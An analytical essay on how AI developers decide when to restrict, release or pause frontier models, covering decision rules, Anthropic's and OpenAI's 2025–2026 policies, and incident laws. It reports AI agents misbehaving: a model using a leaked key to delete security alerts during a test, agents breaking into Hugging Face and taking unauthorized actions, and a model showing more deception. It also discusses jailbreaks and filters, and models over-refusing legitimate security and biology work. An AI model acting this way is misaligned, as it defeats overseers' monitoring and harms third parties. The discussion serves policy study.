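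Even where both premises hold, protections block some legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still would not help with virology or toxicology after Anthropic loosened its biology filters in August 2026. People who develop vaccines and test drugs for safety work in those fields. In cybersecurity, the blocked work includes defence. OpenAI points out that testing a network's defences, searching for flaws and analysing malware all use the same knowledge as attacking. A filter that stops a hospital's security team from finding a flaw can therefore contribute to the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

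These burdens can also last a long time, and a temporary precaution can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A footnote in Version 2.2 warned that there might be "a substantial period" when Anthropic could neither show that a model was near a threshold nor rule it out. Research may not end that period. Anthropic found that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so the question remains open for the newer models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and it was still treating its new models that way in February 2026.

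None of this refutes the argument, but the argument is missing a premise. A developer should act before proof only if the harm the protections are expected to prevent outweighs their drawbacks.

### When waiting costs less

A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the cost of restricting it needlessly, and H the harm done before proof arrives and someone acts on it. Restricting the model now wastes C if the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Waiting costs H if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × H. Waiting is cheaper when

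p × H < (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p < C / (C + H)

The table applies this to two invented cases. In both, needless restriction costs 100 units, which could be millions of dollars. The last two columns assume a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Harm before anyone acts on proof (H) | Break-even probability | Expected cost of restricting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
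| 50 | 67% | 80 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 80 | 20,000 |

When the harm is 50, the developer should wait unless it is at least 67% sure that the model is dangerous. When the harm is 100,000, a 0.1% probability is enough to justify restriction.

Nobody can reliably tell a 0.05% chance of danger from a 0.5% chance. With a break-even point that low, the developer would in practice have to restrict the model unless there was strong evidence that it was safe, which amounts to a precautionary trigger. The rule therefore supports precautionary triggers where the possible harm is far greater than the burden of protection, and waiting for better evidence where it is not.

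The speed of detection also matters, because H includes all the harm done until someone acts. Suppose attackers do 10 units of harm a month. If detecting the misuse and responding takes two months, H is 20 and the break-even probability is 83%. If it takes eight months, H is 80 and the probability falls to 56%. Waiting is therefore much easier to justify for a developer that finds misuse quickly and can withdraw the model than for one that publishes the model's weights, which it cannot take back.

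### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that protections work perfectly. If they would prevent only half of the harm, only half of H counts in favour of acting early, and the break-even probabilities rise from 67% to 80% and from 0.1% to 0.2%. The same adjustment applies when attackers could use another company's model, because restricting one model prevents little harm if attackers can download an equally useful one.

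It also treats C as a one-time cost, although a restriction costs more the longer it lasts. At 100 units a year, a three-year grey zone raises C to 300. The break-even probability then rises to 86% if the harm is limited, but only to 0.3% if it is catastrophic. A long grey zone therefore weakens the case for precautions much more when the possible harm is moderate than when it is enormous.

Another omission is that protections take access away from legitimate users even when the model is dangerous. Subtracting this loss from H accounts for it and makes early action somewhat less attractive when H is small. In the limited case, where H is only 50 and restriction causes a loss of 100, restricting the model would never be worthwhile.

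The most important omission may be that a developer bears most of the cost of restricting its product, while other people would bear most of the harm from an epidemic. Suppose a company bears all of C but only 1% of a harm of 100,000. It would then count H as only 1,000, and waiting would look better to it until the probability of danger reached 9%. For society as a whole, the break-even probability is still 0.1%. A company could reason honestly and still wait far too long, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer.

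The numbers are also guesses. Estimates of C, the cost of protection, can draw on blocked requests and lost customers, but H, the harm, may concern an event that has never happened. Two people can use the rule to find out whether they disagree about the harm, the cost of protection or the probability, but it can't settle a dispute about how bad a biological attack would be.

### OpenAI's provisional High ratings

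In December 2025, before any of its models had passed its tests for the High level of cybersecurity capability, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A company that waited for a clear result before building safeguards could easily have finished them too late.

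In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed all three of the company's tests, whose pass marks OpenAI calls "canary thresholds". It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But it solved none of the security company Irregular's challenges, which required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

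One of the failed scenarios shows how hard such results can be to interpret. The model had to break into a network without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, but then found a key that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left in a log, used the key to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI removed the key, the model failed. A strict examiner would record a failure, since the designers had not intended that route. But real networks also contain forgotten keys, and a real attacker would count this as a success.

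OpenAI attached fairly light protections to the High rating. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful actions, monitored conversations, and kept a record of each account's risky behaviour. Logged-in users kept the advanced cyber abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. With protections this light, a mistaken High rating would do little harm, which made it easier to justify acting on uncertain evidence.

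In August 2026, OpenAI used the same reasoning for the higher Critical level. After a few days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI isolated testing environments, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. It paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. These tests before release led to action within days, much less time than Anthropic's cases of misuse took to become public.

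### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained the precautionary trigger that led the company to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. Under the policy, if the stronger safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use a quick substitute, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for some subjects. If no substitute was adequate, it had to withdraw the model. If a model needed stronger security, Anthropic also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until that security was in place.

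This trigger became harder to apply to automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the relevant threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". To avoid depending on those assessments, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This precaution had a very low C because it required only a report.

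Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and has the same basic structure as version 3.0.

| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if Anthropic cannot rule out a threshold? | Act as though the model has crossed it | Assess the risk and explain the decision in a published Risk Report |
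| What protects against known chemical and biological weapons? | ASL-3 safeguards once a model needs them | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| What if stronger safeguards are not ready? | Use substitutes, withdraw the model or pause training | Firm promises to delay only in limited situations that depend on competitors |
| Is there a cyber threshold? | No, but cyber operations are under "ongoing assessment" | No, and the table of thresholds does not mention them |
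| Who makes the decision? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with approval from the board and an oversight trust in some cases |

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and must state in them whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments.

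Anthropic's decision to drop cyber operations is surprising. It came about three months after the company published the espionage case in November 2025, and in the same month that OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic gave no explanation and suggest that it may have come to think such risks unlikely to be catastrophic. That would be consistent with the limited harm done by the 2025 attacks. But Anthropic did not add a new threshold after reporting the best-known case of observed misuse.

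Anthropic nevertheless held back Mythos Preview in April because of its cyber abilities, so a company can act cautiously without a formal threshold. But without one, outsiders could not have known in advance what result would lead Anthropic to restrict a model, or cited the policy to object if the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone.

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times, and several of the revisions changed the thresholds. In version 3.0, the threshold for new kinds of biological weapons concerned damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, it concerned damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which is a stricter standard for Anthropic because it covers less severe weapons. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated AI research does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up the work but overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic admits that this threshold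 "has proven difficult to operationalize". These revisions make it hard to say whether a future model has crossed the threshold Anthropic originally intended.

### Karnofsky's two lines

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he explains that he now thinks it was wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. In practice there were two points far apart, one at each end of the grey zone. Anthropic reached the first with Opus 4 and had still not reached the second when it rewrote the policy.

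The gap matters because the old policy would have required Anthropic, once it crossed the higher thresholds, to protect its models against theft by the most capable states. Karnofsky thought the company might cross those thresholds within two years and saw no way to build such protection in time without stopping or greatly slowing its work. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act too, but it found it hard to make a strong case when it was unsure whether its models had crossed one.

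He also says the thresholds put pressure on how models were assessed. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have been very damaging to the company, with little benefit to the public as he saw it, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He thinks the best targets are ambitious but achievable, and that people will write more honest risk reports if a particular conclusion does not automatically bring severe consequences.

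The decision rule helps show what is right in Karnofsky's two points. The ASL-3 safeguards were affordable, so acting on uncertain evidence made sense. If a requirement instead cost 10,000 units, the break-even probability for a harm of 100,000 would rise from 0.1% to 9%, and a developer could need considerably more evidence before acting. One sensible response is to require moderate protections once a developer can no longer rule out a danger, and to reserve the most expensive measures for stronger evidence or greater possible harm. Karnofsky's points therefore support having two triggers rather than none.

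Critics think version 3 gave up too much. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that it sets no condition that a model must meet before release. Developers should make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but Anthropic judges its own argument, and a company that badly wants to release a model can probably convince itself. He also cites the view that voluntary self-regulation has failed if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure abilities when the result might force it to stop.

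That last criticism is powerful. If severe consequences distort a company's measurements, somebody else could do the measuring instead of the consequences being removed. Version 3.4 only partly adopts this remedy. It requires outside review when a model could automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, or when the company's oversight trust asks for it. Karnofsky replies that few organisations have the expertise and independence to review such reports, and that a careless reviewer could do damage. His reply is a better reason to introduce outside review gradually than to set such strict conditions for requiring it.

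One commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old thresholds as firm commitments, and that outsiders could not tell what the company would do from a promise it could revise whenever it liked. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed revision, and that changing it took him about a year of effort. The commenter also thinks that waiting for a model to reach some ability has failed as an approach, and would prefer limits on the computing power used in training. Such limits need no test of dangerous abilities, so the grey zone does not arise. But they would also restrict harmless large models and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

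Williams and Freund started out critical and became more favourable. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow, and they value the new reports. But they say the company is still "grading its own homework" and could easily have made some promises, such as requiring the board's approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. That requirement would answer part of thezvi's objection by adding a check before release, without fixing in advance exactly which test score would block it.

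### Restricted release

Restricted release reduces the loss from acting early, because some legitimate users keep the abilities that other people lose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, with H at 50. Waiting has an expected loss of 25, and a full restriction that loses 100 if needless has an expected loss of 50. If restricted release loses only 20 when needless and prevents 80% of the harm, its expected loss is 15, made up of 10 from needless restriction and 5 from the harm it fails to prevent. This is the lowest expected loss of the three options, even though restricted release protects less than a full restriction.

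Companies have restricted access in quite different ways. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI gave logged-in users access to GPT-5.3-Codex until their behaviour raised concerns, and it could also send risky requests to a weaker model. OpenAI monitored even approved users, who could lose access if they often asked for help with harmful actions. OpenAI's approach lets small companies and independent researchers benefit more, but it gives an attacker time to work before the system detects the misuse.

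Both versions depend on telling trustworthy users from others. An identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends, and the biology cases in Anthropic's records involved scientists with genuine institutional ties. Attackers can also get a trusted customer's access through stolen keys or resellers. Limiting access to well-known organisations avoids some of these problems, but it favours organisations that already have good security teams over the hospitals and small firms that may need help most.

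Restricted release also provides less evidence from misuse. If only 50 organisations can use a model, the absence of attacks reveals almost nothing about what criminals could do with it. A developer that plans to widen access needs some other reason to think this is safe, such as better safeguards or patches for the flaws the model has found. It also has limited time. OpenAI expects powerful cyber abilities to spread quickly, so it sees its restrictions mainly as a first step and expects to rely more on stronger defences later. On that view, a restricted release succeeds if defenders use the head start, even if the ability eventually spreads.

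### Moving the line after an attack

Evidence from an attack comes too late to prevent that attack, but it can improve the threshold for later models. A test score is useful for setting a threshold only if someone knows what models with that score can do outside the test, and an attack provides one example.

A developer might require stronger safeguards when a model scores 80 on a hacking test, then discover that attackers have used a released model that scored 60 to do what the threshold was meant to prevent. Suppose the developer retests the model with the attackers' supporting software and a similar budget, and the score rises to 75. The original test underestimated the model by 15 points, and the threshold was also too high, because the model scores below 80 even when tested properly.

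A weaker model might have managed the same attack, so moving the threshold to 75 would not be enough. The developer should therefore give older models the same software and have them attempt a safe copy of the operation. If a model that scores 65 succeeds and one that scores 55 fails, the threshold belongs between those scores, and a cautious developer would choose 55. The developer should then check every other model it offers against the new threshold, including those already released.

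Existing policies contain parts of this procedure. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to reassess released models and required a new assessment once six months of improvements in prompting and supporting software had accumulated. A confirmed attack that exceeded what the company expected from its tests would be a good reason to reassess sooner. The policy also called for Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that its safeguards were keeping risk within the accepted range. A company could likewise write down, before release, which kinds of misuse would prove its assessment of a model's abilities wrong.

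Retesting can also reveal ordinary mistakes. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. It had also promised a safety buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up of its models, but the tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic considered the risk from these errors small. It later dropped the fixed buffer because it did not think the science was good enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Comparing test scores with real attacks is one way to estimate the right size.

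Outsiders cannot do this for the 2025 campaigns, because Anthropic's reports do not name the Claude model the attackers used. Publishing the name, the supporting software and the model's scores under the same conditions would make an incident much more useful to other developers. Even then, a skilled hacker can get more out of a weak model, so a developer that attributes the whole result to the model will set the threshold too low.

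Developers can also raise thresholds. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it stopped treating a certain level of autonomous ability as an automatic reason for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought that level needed them. Raising a threshold also requires evidence, and a period without observed misuse is poor evidence that the change is safe.

### Fitting thresholds to the last attack

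A threshold based on past attacks may miss new kinds of attack. OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model fell short on one of the three skills that past incidents of severe harm had required. But AI agents may not need the same skills as the attackers in those incidents. Claude was unreliable in the 2025 espionage campaign, so the operators checked its results. Attackers who can run thousands of cheap attempts may also be able to tolerate many failures.

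This shows that a skill needed in every past case may not be needed in every possible case, and a model that lacks the skill is safe only if every possible case needs it. OpenAI may still have been right about GPT-5.2-Codex, since no known AI-assisted attack has caused harm on the scale its framework addresses.

Safeguards have the same problem. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter on Fable 5 blocks over 99% of attempts to use a particular jailbreak, one that had prompted US export controls. That figure does not show how well the filter blocks techniques that nobody has reported. Even for the known jailbreak, if 1% of attempts got through, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

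Learning from incidents also draws attention to the dangers that produce many of them. A company that based its priorities on recent cases would keep refining its cyber thresholds and neglect biology, where waiting for an incident could do the most harm.

A developer could check a threshold by setting it using the 2025 attacks and then seeing whether it would have identified the models involved in the 2026 attacks. If it would not, the threshold probably fits the earlier attacks too closely. A developer can also search for attacks that have not happened yet. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways past the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic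 considered this goal met in October. The system tests safeguards, not the models' underlying abilities, but developers could search for overlooked abilities in a similar way.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying fixed tests in its policy because it reasoned that they might miss new risks or turn out to be too strict. It instead required a broader argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Such an argument can account for attacks that nobody has yet attempted, but it also gives the company more room to reach the conclusion it wants. A developer could limit that room and still cover new risks by keeping a few fixed tests as a minimum. If any of these tests failed to rule out danger, the developer would always add protections, and it could use the broader argument only to add more.

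## Observed misuse as a reason to pause

A developer that moves a threshold after an attack treats its later models differently but keeps working on them. It could instead stop that work. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times in 2026, but they attributed the pauses to test results, their own agents' behavior and weak safeguards, not to attacks by criminals or spies.

### Three things a developer can stop

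Pausing training delays the next, stronger model but changes nothing for people who use the current ones. Pausing release keeps a finished model away from the public. Withdrawing a released model ends the access people already have, but a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it.

The right choice depends on where the danger is. Someone attacking hospitals with a released model can continue during a pause in training, so only withdrawing the model or improving its safeguards would affect that attacker. Pausing release helps if the next model would be more useful to attackers. Pausing training makes most sense when the danger arises inside the company, for example if the model might break out of its test environment or thieves might steal it.

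### After the campaigns of 2025

In its November 2025 post on the espionage campaign, Anthropic asked why it should keep developing and releasing models that attackers could misuse on this scale. It answered that the abilities used in the attack also make Claude crucial for defence, and that its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. It banned the attackers' accounts, expanded its detection and improved the filters that flag malicious activity.

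Anthropic's release schedule shows no sign of a pause. Sonnet 4.5 came out about two weeks after the company detected the campaign. Opus 4.5 followed on November 24, 2025, eleven days after the public report, and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The first clear change came in April, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because cybercriminals and spies could abuse it, as Davies (2026) reports in *Why Anthropic’s most powerful AI model Mythos Preview is too dangerous*. Cybercriminals and spies had already abused weaker Claude models, which may have made the concern more credible, but the evidence about Mythos Preview itself came from tests.

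Anthropic's argument about defence is a good reason to give defenders access to a model, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave some defenders access without opening the model to everyone, but it left smaller defenders with models that often refuse security work, a problem The Next Web calls the security industry's "standing complaint".

### What led to pauses in 2026

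The table lists the main pauses of 2026, sorted by what prompted them.

| What prompted the pause | When | Who acted | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview |
| Tests | August | OpenAI | Some internal work with Astra |
| Tests | September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Agents' conduct | Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, for two weeks |
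| Agents' conduct | Summer | Anthropic | Some cyber tests and some reinforcement learning |
| Agents' conduct | August | OpenAI | The largest training run it had planned |
| Agents' conduct | September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models |
| Government concern | June | US government | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Government concern | June to July | OpenAI | General release of GPT-5.6 |
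| Weak misuse filters | By November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models |
| A higher internal standard | November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model |

The pauses over agents' conduct mostly concerned *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models after its three incidents, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments. Most of this training has resumed, but some tasks remain paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

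OpenAI committed to its two-week pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face. B360's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed its largest planned training run while it checked that the resulting model would behave as expected. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer, and within hours it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press, quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026).

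Three days later, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nach Hacking-Attacken* (2026) connects the cancellation to the company's review of its development after the break-ins. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned the release for October and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so users waited only weeks longer for a new model.

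OpenAI paused Astra in August as a precaution over the model's cyber abilities. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, calls it the first time an AI lab publicly announced slowing a model's development specifically over cybersecurity.

The only withdrawal in the table followed a government order. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models, Reuters reported. The stated reason was possible misuse, not an observed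 attack. The government also had OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 and wanted access limited to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the company's last two pauses together on November 30. They were separate decisions, though some news reports merged them. The company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

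Anthropic had also delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic's current models are not affected (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

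The pause on general release comes closest to a pause triggered by misuse, because it is meant to prevent misuse. But a company can discover through testing that its filters are too weak, and when Amodei explains the pause, he mentions a standard rather than an attack.

Companies probably had two reasons to pause for their own agents' conduct but not for criminals. Pausing makes sense when an agent misbehaves during training, because the training may be the cause and a pause stops the behaviour while engineers look for the fault. Pausing training would do nothing about a criminal who misuses a released model, and the company can ban that account the same day. The less flattering reason is that a company can blame a criminal's attack on the criminal, but it alone is responsible for agents it runs itself.

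### The case for pausing after an attack

An attack is a more persuasive reason to pause than a test score, because legislators and rival companies can cite the victims, dates and stolen files without understanding a benchmark. An attack on real targets also removes the objection that they might be harder to attack than the ones in a test.

The espionage case had these advantages only in part, because the public had little beyond Anthropic's own account. The Hugging Face break-in was much harder to dismiss, since the victim and outside researchers gave their own accounts. So independent confirmation may matter more than whether the attacker was malicious.

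A rule that forced a company to pause after publishing an attack would also discourage it from publishing. Suppose a pause costs the company $100 million, and an outsider has a 10% chance of uncovering an attack that the company conceals. Concealment is cheaper unless the penalty for it exceeds

$100 million / 0.10 = $1 billion

A company could also avoid the pause by not looking for misuse, which is harder to punish, so the rule could weaken the detection it depends on.

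### Why a pause may be the wrong response

A pause that waits for a confirmed attack comes late, and if it stops only training, attackers keep the models they already use.

Better safeguards may also be enough. The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic added a single filter against one technique that Amazon researchers had flagged. The Commerce Department's AI standards centre reviewed the safeguards before access was restored, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the filter was sufficient. If it was, withdrawing the model from everyone was a very disruptive way to get it, and otherwise the government restored access too early.

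Pausing training would have been a poor response to attacks like those of 2025, because the harm was limited and the weak points were in the safeguards and detection around released models. Pausing release is more justified when an attack shows that the developer's tests missed an ability. The developer would use the same tests to judge its next model, so it should fix them before releasing that model. Training could continue in the meantime, unless the missed ability also made the model dangerous inside the company.

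Few would object to withdrawing a model that had enabled a deadly biological attack, but a policy of acting only after such an attack would have failed to prevent it.

### Pausing alone

A company that pauses by itself may lose ground to less careful rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead.

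In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky objects that a pause on ambiguous evidence would also fail to persuade anyone. He expects that others would mostly see such a pause by one company alone as "crying wolf", and that it would make Anthropic look deluded while helping its rivals raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, and that a company loses this position if it drops back. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity, so he doesn't see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them slow down.

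Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be the best way to sound the alarm in some future situations, depending on the evidence and the politics. But he thinks nobody can define those situations well enough to commit to a pause in advance.

A comment under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts illustrative numbers on the worry about rivals. If a company thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does, stopping alone would seem to lower the chance of a good outcome.

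This leaves out the chance that stopping persuades the others. Suppose that happens with probability r, and that a joint slowdown would have a 90% chance of going well. Stopping alone is better if

0.9r + 0.6(1 − r) > 0.8, which gives r > 67%

If the company trusted its rival more and put the rival's chance at 75%, r would only need to exceed 33%. The argument against stopping alone therefore depends heavily on each company's belief that it is safer than its rivals, which every company has an interest in holding. The calculation also assumes that stopping gives up the lead entirely. A short pause risks much less, though it probably persuades fewer people.

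Those who want earlier action think the persuasion should start now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, waiting for compelling evidence wastes the time in which negotiation could work. Amodei, by contrast, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, although he favours slowing down.

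Anthropic's November delay gives some evidence of how people react when one company slows down alone. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's price is weak evidence, but investors at least did not treat the company as deluded. However, one sceptical commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was going to spend the time on later stages of training anyway.

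The delay was also small. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that it pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, because other research continues. They think the true figure is slightly higher. In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would slow down alone "by a significant amount" because of a policy like Anthropic's. The November delay doesn't clearly refute that prediction.

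Observed misuse could make a company that pauses alone look less like it is crying wolf, since it could point to victims. But the 2025 campaigns proved only a moderate danger, and a company that halted its most advanced research over them would have struggled to explain why bans and filters were not enough. Karnofsky's warning seems right for that case. It is less convincing when tests have already shown a much worse danger, as they did for Mythos Preview and Astra, because the evidence is no longer ambiguous.

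### Reporting laws and powers to halt

California and the European Union both require developers to report certain incidents, but neither automatically requires them to stop when one occurs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is a thousandth of the $1 billion needed in the concealment example.

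Most misuse would not count as a critical safety incident. Harm from misuse qualifies if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The espionage campaign would probably meet neither condition, since people approved its main steps and nobody has reported damage on that scale.

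The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The extortion of hospitals and emergency services could plausibly qualify. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

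The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An incident report could lead to a withdrawal in Europe, but only after officials had judged the case. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which would be enough to discourage concealment in the example.

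American officials have shown that they can halt access to a model without such a procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish its June order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export-control law that raises legal questions. A senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). When Lutnick withdrew it, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Neither Anthropic nor its customers could have known in advance what would trigger or end such an order.

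The government has since worked on a process for reviewing models before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework that officials showed to selected companies in August left it unclear what counted as a sufficient national risk, who would review the models and how long a review would take. Lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). This followed incidents in which the companies' own systems had misbehaved.

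In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their main concern was again not misuse but AI that speeds up the building of more AI, which could become dangerous without any criminal being involved.

Amodei proposes legislation that would require developers to disclose serious incidents publicly and let the government block a release, or even training inside a company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secretive. A disclosed attack could be evidence in that process, but officials would still have to decide whether it justified a halt. Lifland supports the power to block but thinks contested judgments are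 unavoidable because risk assessment is poor.

### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

Anthropic has called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The word "lawful" probably refers to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so companies would need a government's permission or participation. The participants would then have to agree on which incidents count, who verifies them and what ends the pause.

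A rule based on damage alone would probably trigger a pause too late. None of the published cases would clearly meet California's figures. A rule that counted break-ins would give odd results. If it required AI-assisted break-ins at ten or more organisations, it would cover the lone hacktivist of 2026, who broke into at least 14, but not the state-sponsored espionage campaign, which broke into about four. Such a rule could also trigger pauses too often. Five qualifying attacks a year, each followed by a six-week pause, would stop work for 30 weeks.

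A better rule might require a pause when an attack contradicts what the developer wrote before release about its model's limits, even if the attack does little damage. Developers could try to escape this rule by making vague or very pessimistic predictions, so an outside body would need to approve them. A separate rule based on damage could cover attacks that everyone had expected but that did more harm than anyone had accepted.

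The group could first hold back new releases while each member tested its own models with the attackers' methods, and pause training only if a model crossed a threshold that made further training dangerous. All members should take part, because an attack on one company's model is evidence about similar models elsewhere, and because otherwise the company that looked hardest for misuse would be punished for finding it.

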